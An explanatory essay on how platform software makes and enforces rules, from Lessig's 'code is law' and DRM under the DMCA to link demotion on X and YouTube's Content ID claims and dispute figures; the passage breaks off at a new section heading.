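# From "code is law" to "law is code": how platform software makes, applies and hides rules

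## Platforms, rules and software: the basic ideas

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, defines a platform as a service that stores what its users send in and, at their request, shows it to the public (Council of the EU, 2022). Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) are examples. The company that runs a platform and controls its software is the platform operator. Everything users do on the service passes through that software, so the operator decides who can open an account, what a post can contain, who sees it and when the account closes. Some operators do this for more people than any state governs. In *The Expansion of Algorithmic Governance*, Samer Hassan and Primavera De Filippi put Facebook at more than 2 billion users in 2017 and objected that a handful of private actors write the rules for them into source code.

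In 1999 the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described this power with the slogan "code is law", meaning that software constrains what people can do, as law does, no matter who wrote the software. In 2016 and 2017 Hassan and De Filippi reversed the phrase to "law is code" to describe how lawmakers increasingly draft and define legal rules as software, as well as using software to enforce them.

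Hetcher (2000), reviewing Lessig's book in *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage*, found "code is law" an extraordinary claim if taken literally. Positivism dominates modern legal theory, and positivists hold that law is what a recognised authority has laid down. A company's software has no such authority behind it, but it may still function as law, depending on how operators use it.

### Moderation, ranking, demotion, deplatforming

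Moderation is how a platform's operator decides whether to remove, label, restrict or leave up what users post. Staff, software or both can do it. The DSA's definition also includes stopping a post from earning money and suspending its author's account.

In ranking, the software chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces this process through the code that X released in 2025. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it or react in other ways, and the software combines these predictions into a score. Filters before and after scoring drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. The software then adds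 advertisements. The operator decides how much each predicted reaction counts. According to the documentation of Twitter's 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

Demotion means showing a post or account to fewer people without removing it. When the operator does not tell the user, people call it shadow banning. On older web forums, the term meant that a member could go on posting without knowing that nobody else saw the posts. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, explains why operators can hide demotion but can hardly hide removal. A removed post gets no reactions, and its author can check whether it is gone by logging out or asking a friend to look. A demoted post still gets some reactions, and the drop its author sees could just as well come from bored followers, stronger competition or a ranking change that affected everyone.

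Deplatforming is shutting a person, group or service out of a platform, or out of the infrastructure it needs, such as web hosting, app stores or payment services.

### One ban, written four ways

Take an invented social network, Plaza, whose owners want no links to a rival called Lantern. The ban could take four forms:

- A statute: parliament, for whatever reason, passes an act under which anyone who posts a link to Lantern on Plaza pays a fine of 100 euros.
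- A term of service: Plaza's conditions of use forbid such links, and staff remove the posts they find and suspend repeat offenders.
- A publication check: the software compares every draft with Lantern's web address and refuses to publish a match.
- A ranking factor: the software publishes the post but multiplies its score by 0.1.

| | Who wrote it | Can users know it? | Can users break it? | Who can grant an exception? |
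|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Yes, the state publishes it | Yes, at the risk of a fine | Prosecutors, judges, parliament |
| Term of service | Plaza's lawyers and managers | Yes, if they read the terms | Yes, at the risk of removal or suspension | Plaza's staff |
| Publication check | Plaza's engineers, on managers' orders | In part: an error message reveals that a check exists | No, though they can look for ways round it | Whoever can change the code |
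| Ranking factor | Plaza's engineers | Hardly | There is nothing to break, since Plaza allows the link | Whoever can change the factor |

Suppose a reporter wants to link to a page on Lantern to warn readers about a scam there. Under the statute, her post goes up, and nothing more happens unless a prosecutor pursues the case and a court hears it. Either can decide that parliament did not mean to ban warnings about fraud. She can also break the law openly and accept the penalty in protest.

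The term of service works in much the same way, except that Plaza writes the rule, enforces it and judges disputes about it. She can still read the rule, quote it back at the operator and complain in public. A real example is Twitter's announcement on 18 December 2022 that it would no longer allow "free promotion" of seven named platforms, among them Facebook, Instagram and Mastodon, and would remove posts that linked to them, according to Axios' *Twitter to ban accounts promoting some social media competitors* (2022). The written rule had exceptions: users could cross-post from the banned sites, and anyone could still buy advertising for them (Engadget, *Twitter briefly banned links and username mentions relating to Facebook, Instagram*, 2022). Because people could read the rule, they could attack it within hours. Twitter polled its users on whether such a policy should exist, and nearly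 87 percent of the votes were against it when Engadget reported. By that evening the company had deleted both the announcement and the page with the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter bans promotion links to rival services* (2022).

With the publication check, the reporter presses the button and gets an error. The software blocks her post before she can break the rule by publishing the link, and she can't argue her case because no person looks at the post. She can try to get round the check with a screenshot, or by spelling the address out in words. Only someone with access to the code can let the link through, perhaps by adding her account to a list of exemptions. An operator can also slow down access to a link instead of blocking it. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Admits X is Throttling Links* recounts the Washington Post's finding in August 2023 that X was delaying clicks on links to Facebook,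 Bluesky, Substack and the New York Times.

The ranking factor gives her no error. Suppose her post would score 40 for a certain follower and needs 12 to appear anywhere that follower is likely to scroll. The factor lowers its score to 4, so the follower is unlikely to see it. X's 2025 code has a factor of this form for a different purpose. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, unless X has set another value outside the published code.

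Links on X show how little users can learn about a factor like Plaza's. In October 2023 Elon Musk, X's owner, told users that links "don't get as much attention", according to Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023). Many began putting the link in the first reply instead. Two years later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, denied that there was a penalty. Roboin's *Is "posts with links are penalized" on X a myth?* (2025) gives his explanation that readers who open a link forget to come back and like the post. In July 2026 Musk wrote that X had not penalised links "for over a year", which implies that it once had. PPC Land's *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026) quotes the exchange, and Kanchwala's *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed* (2026) reports that creators who were still putting their links in replies were surprised.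 Anyone can look up the date on which a statute was repealed, but these users went on following X's rule for a year after it ended, if it ever existed.

Outside measurements do not settle whether X penalizes links. In October 2024 one user posted the same text with and without a link and got 3,670 views with it and 65,400 without. The gap is huge, but it comes from a single pair of posts, and PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* (2026) relies heavily on it. In April 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, compared the 200 most recent posts of 18 large publishers. MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X* reports that publishers that relied on links got markedly less engagement. Either a penalty or the forgetful readers Bier describes would produce that pattern.

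X has since become somewhat more open. In August 2026 it published the code that affects a post's visibility, along with a tool that shows users any labels on their posts or accounts that might limit their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). A month later the tool began to show when X had withheld a post under a country's law, and in which country (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*). The tool helps with labels, but the value of a factor named in the published code may be stored elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of X's 2025 code by how much an outsider can learn from them, from parts whose logic and numbers are both public to parts that appear only as a name. The components that decide which posts are dropped and how the rest rank fell into the two least open classes. For these, an outsider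 can see at most that the software calls a hidden service or model and which signals it returns, but not how it produces them.

### Before or after, precise or open

Ex post enforcement punishes a breach afterwards, while ex ante enforcement prevents it. The statute and the term of service work ex post, and the publication check works ex ante. Hassan and De Filippi distinguish legal rules, which lay down what people shall or shall not do, from technical rules, which determine what they can or cannot do. Ex ante enforcement needs no police or court, and few people get past it. But it also removes the chance for a prosecutor or judge to let the reporter's warning through, so any mistake in the rule affects everyone it covers.

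The ranking factor falls somewhere between the two. It takes effect after the user has posted the link but before most readers reach it, and it applies again each time the software assembles a feed.

How precisely a rule is worded is separate from when it is enforced. "No more than 50 km/h" is a precise rule, and "drive with care" is an open standard, but police and courts ordinarily enforce both after the fact (ex post). A speed limiter in the engine could enforce the 50 km/h limit in advance (ex ante). It could not do the same for "drive with care", because someone has to judge what care required on that street and in that weather. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever judges the act gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore cost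 more to write, and standards cost more to follow and to apply. A platform operator writes a rule once and applies it millions of times a day, so it has good reason to prefer rules even without considering software.

Precise rules can cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. Plaza's ban on Lantern's web address blocks the reporter's harmless warning but misses a screenshot that tells everyone to move to Lantern. Twitter's 2022 policy combined precise and open-ended wording. It named seven banned platforms, which software can easily check links against, but it also covered accounts created "solely for the purpose" of promoting a rival, which requires judging motives. Even the precise part went beyond what a simple address check could catch, because the policy also forbade giving one's username on a banned platform without a link,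 according to the wording in Pixel Envy's *Twitter Bans Links to Other Social Media Platforms*. Software that follows written instructions can apply rules but struggles with standards, though Hassan and De Filippi expected machine learning to narrow the gap.

### When an operator's choice has the force of a rule

Most of the choices that operators make in software do not resemble rules. As a working test, a choice has the force of a rule when it is general, the operator applies it to everyone in its scope, people who go against it face a consequence, and it is hard to escape.

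Each part of the definition excludes something. A moderator who deletes one post in a bad temper has made no general choice. A ban that Plaza announces but never enforces has not been applied, and Twitter's policy, withdrawn within the day, was hardly applied either. A new layout for the home page applies to everyone, but nobody can go against it, so no consequence follows. The last part concerns the platform's size and how much its users depend on it. If a chess club bans links to Lantern on its message board, the members can set up another board in an afternoon, whereas users who left Plaza would lose the contacts and audience they have built up there.

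If Plaza is large and enforces its ban, all four versions pass. The test does not depend on who wrote a rule or whether it was published, so the secret ranking factor counts as much as the statute. It also does not determine whether the rule is fair or whether a court would recognise it as law.

Ranking software can put some posts at a disadvantage even when nobody has written a rule against them. PPC Land argues that links lose reach on X in this way. The code that X released in January 2026 contains no rule about links. It contains a model that predicts 19 kinds of reaction, and following a link out of X is not one of them. Readers who leave do not reply or repost, so the model learns to predict few reactions to posts with links. One can object that some post has to come last in any ranking, and that a low place is no punishment. Leerssen answers by defining demotion as an adjustment to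 a post's relevance score after the software has computed it from engagement. On that definition Plaza's factor of 0.1 is a demotion and the learned pattern is not. Leerssen grants that operators also hold power over ranking through design, which the definition does not cover. The four-part test does cover design, if we apply it to the choice of which reactions to predict. If PPC Land is right about the mechanism, someone at X chose the 19 reactions. That choice applies to every post, and people who post links lose some readers because of it and cannot opt out without giving up their audience on X.

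## 1997 to 2006: the claim that code is law

The idea that software makes rules is slightly older than Lessig's slogan. In *Lex Informatica* (1997), Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor who specialised in privacy, argued that governments are not the only source of rules about information, because a network's technical capabilities and its designers' choices also bind its users. He took the title from *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed among themselves as they travelled between territories with different rulers.

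Cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer to recognise her later, are an example. Netscape built them into its browser in 1995 and nobody seemed to notice, according to the 1999 article *The Code Is the Law*. Users could switch cookies off, but the browser accepted them by default. By choosing that default, a software company had in effect decided whether websites could track their visitors. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise such choices as rules and to use them. A government that worried about tracking could press for a different default as well as fine websites.

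Reidenberg hoped that rules of design could secure basic fairness, as the merchants' customs had. In *Lex Reformatica*, Katyal (2022) revisits that hope after some 25 years of light regulation and asks who won and lost. In one of her cases, Facebook let advertisers exclude racial groups from seeing housing advertisements until a fair-housing organisation sued. The option in the advertising menu worked as a rule. Unlike medieval merchants, who could refuse to deal with one another, the people it shut out had no say in it and no way of knowing about it.

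### Four constraints on a smoker

In *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998), a talk he gave in Taipei, Lessig named four things that constrain what a person does: law, social norms, the market and "architecture". He used "architecture" to mean the world as a person finds it, even if other people built it that way. Examples are a wall she can't see through and a library with no wheelchair ramp. On a network, the architecture is the software and hardware, which Lessig called code.

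A year later Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, used smoking to show how a government can work through all four. (The title answers a judge, Frank Easterbrook, who had told a conference that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a law of the horse.)

| Constraint | How it affects a smoker | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A fine for lighting up in the wrong place | Ban smoking in more places |
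| Norms | Other people's disapproval | Pay for a campaign against smoking |
| Market | The price of a packet | Tax cigarettes |
| Architecture | The nicotine, which makes it hard to stop | Make manufacturers reduce the nicotine |

Lessig called the ban direct regulation, since the state tells smokers what to do and punishes those who don't. The campaign, the tax and the nicotine limit are indirect, because the state uses them to change norms, prices or the cigarette itself, which then changes how much people smoke. The constraints also differ in timing. Punishment under law and norms mostly comes after the act, while price and architecture, such as a brick wall, constrain people at the moment they act.

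Lessig thought that indirect regulation of code would be the most effective regulation online, and his main example was children and pornography. In a shop, all four constraints keep the two apart. The law forbids the sale, adults disapprove of it, magazines cost money, and the shopkeeper can see that the customer is a child. The first two depend on the last, because sellers can't turn children away unless they can recognize them. Website operators in the 1990s could not tell whether a visitor was a child. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against indecent material online, relying heavily on how hard it was to separate children from adults there.

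Lessig objected that the court had treated the network's design as a fact of nature, and he sketched a statute to change that design. Browser makers would have to offer a "kids' mode" that parents could lock with a password and that would signal to every website that the user was a minor. Sites receiving the signal would have to block material harmful to minors and collect almost no data. Two companies made 90 percent of browsers, so the state would have few firms to watch, and the FBI could test websites with a program that browsed in kids' mode and recorded what it could access. The statute would change what children could do without ordering them to do anything. Lessig preferred it to digital identity certificates, which might also record citizenship or residence and so make many other controls possible.

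Lessig's evidence that a network's design was a matter of choice came from two universities. At Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a socket in the wall and use the internet anonymously. The provost, a free-speech scholar, had told the technicians that the university would protect speech as fully as the First Amendment does. At Harvard, people had to register their machines first, and the university could trace what each machine did. Both networks ran on the same internet protocols. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) complained that Americans thought of liberty as freedom from government and so overlooked regulation by code.

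Indirect regulation can weaken political accountability by hiding who made a rule. Lessig's example was a Reagan administration rule meant to reduce abortions. It required doctors in the family-planning clinics the administration funded to tell patients that advice on abortion was beyond the scope of the programme. Many women would have thought that their own doctor was steering them away from abortion. Voters who dislike a statute know whom to vote out, but a user blocked by a platform may not know whether the company or a government wanted the block. X has a tool that shows which country's law led it to withhold a post, but this helps only on X.

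### Copy protection as a full case

Digital rights management (DRM) is software that controls what buyers can do with a film, a song or a book. DVDs are the best-known early example. In 1996 film studios and electronics makers agreed on the Content Scramble System (CSS) (Samuelson 2003, *DRM {and, or, vs.} the Law*). CSS scrambles the film on the disc, and a player needs a key to unscramble it. Firms needed a licence to build a player because the film industry owned key patents, and they got one only if they agreed to include CSS. A buyer could watch the film on any licensed player, but someone who copied the files to a computer got scrambled data.

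Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox PARC, had described a more ambitious approach called "trusted systems". One machine would transfer a digital book only to another that enforced the same conditions, so those conditions would still apply after the transfer. A publisher could set different prices for reading the book once and reading it a hundred times, and charge separately for lending it or copying a page. In principle, the publisher of a printed book could write the same conditions into a contract, but enforcing them would require monitoring every reader.

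Copyright law gives the owner much less control than software can. Copyright expires, and in the United States fair use allows some quotation and parody without permission. Libraries may also make certain copies, such as those that preserve works in their collections. These exceptions limit what the owner can win in court. If a critic quotes two paragraphs and the publisher sues, she can plead fair use. But if the publisher's software stops her from copying the paragraphs, the publisher has no need to sue, and she never gets to use that defence.

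Programmers would also struggle to write fair use into the software. Whether a copy is fair depends on its purpose, how much the copier takes and how the copy affects the owner's sales, and a judge weighs all this afterwards. The software receives the same request to copy from a critic as from a pirate. Samuelson notes that the languages publishers used to write DRM permissions had no terms for fair use. A library's right to copy is easier to turn into conditions a program could check, such as whether the user is a library. Someone would still have to build that check, and Lessig saw little incentive for publishers to make their locks less complete.

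DRM also gave publishers control that copyright never had. Samuelson pointed out that they could lock up works whose copyright had expired, control what people did with a film in their own homes, and force viewers to watch commercials and FBI warnings. She thought the name "digital rights management" was misleading, because the software manages permissions and leaves out users' rights.

Any lock of this kind can be broken. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, figured out how CSS worked, and a program called DeCSS could then unscramble the discs. The US Congress had already provided for such cases in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The act bans breaking a technical measure that controls access to a work. It also bans making or distributing tools for breaking access controls or other protections, such as copy controls. But it does not ban the act of breaking a copy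 control. Samuelson reads this omission as deliberate, meant to leave people with lawful access to a work free to bypass a copy control to make fair use of it.

The first important court decision came in 2000, after film studios sued Corley, whose magazine *2600* had posted the unscrambling program DeCSS on its website while covering the controversy. The court treated CSS as an access control. Since every viewing of a DVD goes through CSS, anyone who unscrambles a disc by other means breaks the DMCA's ban on circumvention, even if she owns the disc. Copyright law may well allow a critic to use twenty seconds of a film in an online review, but on the court's reading she breaks the DMCA when she unscrambles the disc, and so does whoever gives her the program. Lessig had argued before the case that Congress was protecting the code more strongly than the copyright. He thought it could have made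 circumvention an aggravating factor in prosecutions for copyright infringement, which would not have affected the critic.

The DMCA has narrow exceptions. They cover some encryption research, security testing and work to make programs compatible, and they let parents break a lock to control what their children see. A non-profit organisation can break one to decide whether to buy a work. A library can use that exception to examine an electronic book before buying it, but not to make a preservation copy. The law also caused trouble for researchers. When Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues found weaknesses in the recording industry's digital watermarks, a consortium set up by the major labels tried to stop them publishing, arguing that their paper was itself an illegal circumvention technology. The consortium backed down after Felten went to court.

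The industry justified all this as a defence against piracy. Digital copies are perfect and cost nothing, so without a lock a single buyer can supply everyone else. That is a serious argument for some protection, but Samuelson doubted that DRM could provide it, since people would go on swapping unlocked copies over file-sharing networks. She thought its main purpose was to get paying customers used to having fewer rights. When she wrote, several remedies had been adopted or proposed. The European Union had required copyright owners since 2001 to enable users to exercise certain exceptions. Two American scholars had proposed that publishers deposit the keys to their locks with a third party, from whom fair users could get them. Two bills in Congress would have allowed circumvention for lawful uses, but neither became law.

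Lessig saw the same problem in contracts. A judge who enforces a contract also considers whether one side made a mistake, whether performance has become impossible and whether the penalty is excessive. Software that enforces a service's conditions makes none of these checks, though some writers compared it to a contract because users accept the conditions when they sign up. Critics raised the same objection to smart contracts, the blockchain programs of the 2010s. Copy protection moved on to video platforms, whose operators began comparing uploads with registered works.

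### Code that evades the law

DRM used code to extend the reach of copyright owners. File-sharing software did the opposite, and Tim Wu, an American legal scholar who had helped Lessig with his research, built a theory around it. *On Compliance & Code* (Wu, 2003) begins just after the Supreme Court upheld a law that extended copyright terms. Some internet activists wanted to lobby Congress or amend the Constitution, while others argued that programmers should write "law-busting" code, because that was what they were good at. According to the final article, *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003), a group that dislikes a law can put its effort into either changing it or writing software that avoids it. Wu compared the programmer who writes such software to a tax lawyer, who looks for gaps in the tax code and leaves it unchanged.

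Copyright owners had relied on publishers, broadcasters and shops to enforce their rights, because these businesses did most of the copying and selling and were few enough to sue. File-sharing programs exploited this reliance by letting millions of people copy music directly from one another. Copyright law remained the same but became much harder to enforce.

Lessig could fairly reply that he had allowed for this. He had written that code writers might respond to a law by neutralising it, and he listed cases in which code had weakened the state, such as online sales that were hard to tax. So Wu corrected the emphasis of "code is law" more than he refuted it. Wu's argument also works better for file sharing than for platforms, because it depends on who runs the software. A file-sharer has the program on her own computer and can swap it for another, whereas a platform user sends requests to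 software on the operator's machines and can evade its rules only through tricks such as misspelling a forbidden word. Lessig made a related point about open code, meaning software whose source anyone can read and change: if a government forces a feature into it, users can remove the feature.

### How software differs from a wall

In *Regulation by Software* (2005), James Grimmelmann argued that Lessig was mistaken to treat software as a kind of architecture. He agreed that software, like a wall, works without further human decisions and stops an act instead of punishing it afterwards. But software is also plastic, since programmers can build almost any rule that they can describe precisely. For example, a programmer can take a few minutes to write a rule that lets people through on Tuesdays if they joined before 2004, which a builder can't do with a wall.

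Grimmelmann derived four properties from this combination, and CSS had all of them. Software is rule-bound because programmers have to spell out every condition in advance, which is why CSS made no allowance for fair use. It can be opaque, and a buyer found out what her disc would not do by trying it. It is impossible to ignore, so she could at most undo its effects. It can also fail suddenly. A burglar who picks a lock gets into one house, but once Johansen had worked out CSS, other people could unlock DVDs in general. Grimmelmann therefore expected software to work well in online auctions and stock exchanges, but predicted trouble when it was used to restrict digital media.

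Part of this disagreement is about labels. Lessig never thought that code was fixed like brick, and his whole case against the Supreme Court was that people could redesign the network. He classed code with architecture because of how it acts on a person. *Code v2* (2006), the second edition of his book, still described the software and hardware of cyberspace as "a set of constraints on how you can behave". But the difference between code and architecture matters in practice, above all because code can be more opaque. People can usually see a wall, whereas outsiders learn little about how X ranks posts. The claim that software is rule-bound holds up less well now, because a model can learn which posts to rank low without a programmer specifying the condition.

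### Can there be a rule that nobody can break?

Ordinary rules leave people free to disobey, even if they are punished for it. A golf club can fine members who drive their carts off the path, or it can use carts that satellite navigation keeps on the path. Roger Brownsword, a British legal theorist, used such carts to ask whether the second method still gives the driver a rule. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) describe his answer and those of Mireille Hildebrandt and William Lucy before giving their own.

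Brownsword says no, because a rule engages a person's reason. She considers whether she ought to follow it, and she may decide not to. The driver of the new cart has no such decision to make, because the cart makes some actions possible and others impossible. Brownsword still wants lawyers to study the use of such devices, which he calls technological management, because they control behaviour as rules do. On this view, when Plaza's publication check blocks the reporter's scam warning, she has neither obeyed nor disobeyed a rule. Nobody can blame her for trying to post the link, but her good reason for posting it makes no difference, and she can object only to Plaza's decision to install the block.

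Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, holds that technology has a normative force of its own, different from law's. She borrows a distinction from the philosophy of language between regulative rules, which govern conduct that would exist without them, as table manners do for eating, and constitutive rules, which make the conduct possible, as the rules of chess do. Technology that nudges people is regulative, and technology that rules out every alternative is constitutive. Hildebrandt's technological norms do not need an author who intended them, so a platform user would be subject to a norm even where a ranking model had merely learned to show fewer links. The user loses the chance to argue, because software, unlike the written texts lawyers work with, leaves nothing to interpret. Hildebrandt wants designers to build the means of contesting a decision into the system.

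Lucy goes furthest and writes of the "death of law". He argues that modern law treats the people it addresses as identical abstract persons, judges them all by the same general standards and accepts only a limited range of excuses. Technological management, in his view, has none of these features. His argument fits some platform software better than others. Plaza's block applies to every account in the same way, but the reporter loses the chance to plead an excuse. In a feed that the operator adjusts to each person's data, she also loses the assurance that the platform treats her post as it treats everyone else's.

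The legal scholars Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig reply that all three focus too much on the driver of the cart. They agree with Brownsword that a norm exists only where people could do otherwise, and that the driver no longer can. But somebody chose the cart's settings and could have chosen others. When the club changes its method, it stops guiding the drivers and starts guiding the people who design, buy and control the carts. They conclude that regulation of any kind is normative for some people and not for others. They also reject Hildebrandt's idea of norms without authors, which they say works only if one ignores what the designers intended and what duties they had.

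They reply that Lucy compares code with too narrow a picture of law. The laws of crime, contract and personal injury do leave people free to act and let courts decide the consequences. But modern states also issue a great many compliance rules, such as those specifying the exact type of fire alarm a building must have. These rules set out the required steps in advance and leave little to argue about. Software that enforces such steps continues a development that began long before computers.

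As a counter-argument, Lucy suggests that once systems act on patterns in data, even their designers may no longer be involved. Ződi and Bódig call this hypothetical, but concede that their account would fail if nobody were responsible for what the technology does to people. Ranking models have since made the case less hypothetical. The people who chose which reactions X's model predicts are still responsible, but they may not have foreseen the effect on links.

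Brownsword seems right about the user, and Ződi and Bódig seem right about the operator. These views are compatible, and on either one Plaza's block still has the force of a rule, because a failed attempt is a consequence. In practice, the 2025 answer means the reporter should ask who instructed the engineers and which laws bind that person. An outside authority may have set the standard for a golf cart or a fire alarm, but a platform's operator often gives the instructions and employs the people who carry them out.

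Ződi and Bódig accept that this leaves users in a weak position. They describe most platforms' written policies as the tip of an iceberg, with most of the effective norms in code. They read the DSA as mainly regulating procedure. An operator has to run a complaints system and give reasons for its decisions, but it largely decides for itself how far free expression extends on its service. If Plaza took down the reporter's warning, she could demand an explanation and a review, but Plaza would review her complaint under its own ban on links to Lantern.

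## 2007 to 2015: platforms put their own rules into software

US copyright law requires fairly little of a company that hosts other people's videos, and leaves the copyright owner to find the copies. Under the DMCA, the same 1998 act that protects digital locks, a platform operator does not have to pay for its users' infringements if it takes down a work when the owner complains and closes the accounts of repeat offenders. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube and its parent Google for more than $1 billion. That October YouTube released software that looked for copies automatically, which it later named Content ID. Google said the tool went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities", according to Needle's *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* (2007). Public Knowledge (2007), an American group that campaigns for users' rights, replied the same day that the entertainment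 industry had pushed Google into building something that could restrict lawful videos. Both had a point, since no statute required YouTube to build the system but Viacom's lawsuit gave it a strong reason to.

### Content ID, step by step

Suppose a critic gets past a film's copy protection and uploads to YouTube a ten-minute review that includes twenty seconds of the film.

The studio that owns the film has access to Content ID, which YouTube gives only to owners with exclusive rights to a large body of material that users often upload, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. The studio has already sent in a reference file, preferably the whole film, and stated what it owns. It is supposed to exclude anything that belongs to others or to nobody, such as old newsreel footage whose copyright has expired.

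YouTube's software reduces the film to a fingerprint, a compact series of numbers that describes its sound and pictures. It does the same with every upload and looks for stretches that resemble a reference fingerprint. Because it compares fingerprints instead of the files themselves, it can recognise a clip that someone has compressed or saved in another format.

The studio also decides in advance how long a match must be before the software claims a video. According to YouTube's *Best practices for references*, the studio can set a minimum length, or a minimum percentage of the upload or of the film, and can send doubtful matches to its own staff. The software would claim the critic's review if the studio set the minimum at fifteen seconds but not if it set thirty, although fair use has no fixed threshold.

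A claim can block the video, leave it up and take its advertising money, or leave it up and only track how many people watch. The studio also chooses the effect beforehand and can vary it by country. Rightsholders took the money in more than 90 percent of claims in 2025. Copy protection would have stopped the critic from using the clip at all, whereas Content ID usually lets her use it and gives the studio the advertising money. Grosse Ruse-Khan, in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, argues that the debate about such systems has focused too much on blocking and overlooked this shift to making money from users' uploads. The shift helps users in one way, because an owner who earns from a video has less reason to remove it. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) weighs that benefit against the burden that automated enforcement may place on fair use.

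If the critic objects, she can mute or cut the clip, which ends the claim, or she can dispute it. The studio then has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it, or let it expire by doing nothing. If the studio upholds the claim, she can appeal, and the studio has seven days to respond. To reject the appeal, it has to file a removal request under copyright law. YouTube then takes the review down and gives her channel a strike, and several strikes can lead to the channel's closure. She can respond with a counter notification, a legal request to restore the video, and the studio then has to sue to keep the video down.

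The studio therefore reviews its own claim twice before anyone independent looks at it. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* justifies this by saying that the company does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine what counts as fair use. This is reasonable given millions of disputes a year, but it means that the critic can reach a judge only by risking a strike. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit.

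Owners outside Content ID can also request removals, and YouTube can wrongly remove a video as a result. In October 2026 Media Nov Records, a year-old company that posts large numbers of AI-generated music videos on YouTube, claimed to own the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the recording, gave her a strike and rejected two appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov withdrew the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at the news site 404 Media. It said the video had earned no money and had no views, but the video had 125,000 views.

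### What a low dispute rate can show

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. These made up 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site. Almost all Content ID claims are automatic. In 2024, rightsholders with access to Content ID entered only 0.31 percent of actions by hand, or about 6.9 million by TorrentFreak's calculation.

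The main alternative is a public web form, on which anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video.

| In 2025 | Content ID | Public web form |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsholders who used it | 4,454 | 295,531 |
| Usual result | The video stays up and the owner takes advertising money | YouTube removes the video |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51 percent (12.8 million claims) | 9.9 percent (about 267,000 removals) |

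Uploaders won 67.42 percent of their Content ID disputes, so rightsholders gave up roughly 8.7 million claims. Among uploaders who lost and appealed, 75 percent won their appeals.

When YouTube published its first figures of this kind in 2021, it emphasized how few claims were disputed. The low rate shows that most claims cause no conflict that reaches the company. Many uploaders know they used someone else's song and are happy for the owner to run advertisements if the video stays up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, rejected YouTube's suggestion that it adequately protected its creators. EFF pointed out that users can't protest by leaving, because they have nowhere comparable to go.

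The dispute rate cannot show that the undisputed claims are correct. An uploader whose video has 200 views loses a few cents to a wrong claim, and YouTube warns her that disputing it without a valid reason can lead to a removal and a strike. Uploaders contest removals requested through the web form about nineteen times as often as Content ID claims. Part of the gap is probably because they have more to lose from a removal. Another part is due to bad requests, since YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of web-form requests to be likely false ownership claims.

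The share of disputes that uploaders win misleads in the other direction, by overstating how often claims are wrong. YouTube tells people to dispute only if they are confident, so the disputed claims are probably the weakest ones, and the 67 percent can't be applied to the rest. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that YouTube also counts a dispute as won when the claimant fails to answer in time. Some of those claims may have been valid but expired because a label was understaffed.

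An outside test gives a better idea of Content ID's errors. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, choosing works whose copyright status they could check. Content ID claimed 45 percent of the uploads it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those it should have claimed. They blame the wrong claims on copyright trolls, who claim works they do not own, and consider the matching technology itself advanced.

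The share of all claims that are wrong could be well below 45 percent. Suppose both error rates hold and 100 of every 1,000 uploads with music contain only music that nobody may claim. The software would wrongly claim 45 of those 100 and rightly claim 495 of the other 900, so one claim in twelve would be wrong. Users dispute about one claim in 200. Both figures could be true if most people accept wrong claims without disputing them. The dispute rate doesn't include the works that the software misses. These belong mostly to independent labels, and Bechtold and colleagues trace the imbalance mainly to YouTube's decisions about who gets access.

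YouTube has since applied the same design beyond copyright. A person can now claim a video that contains an AI-made copy of their face or voice, and the claim can block the video. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the new grounds for an uploader's objection, including consent and parody. YouTube says it can't judge fair use, but somebody will have to judge parody, and YouTube has not said whether a person will always do so. In December 2026 YouTube began to search for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. The artist decides whether to request removal, according to Diab (2026) in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Meanwhile, European Union law now requires some of what YouTube once did by choice to keep out infringing uploads.

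### Known images and the people who list them

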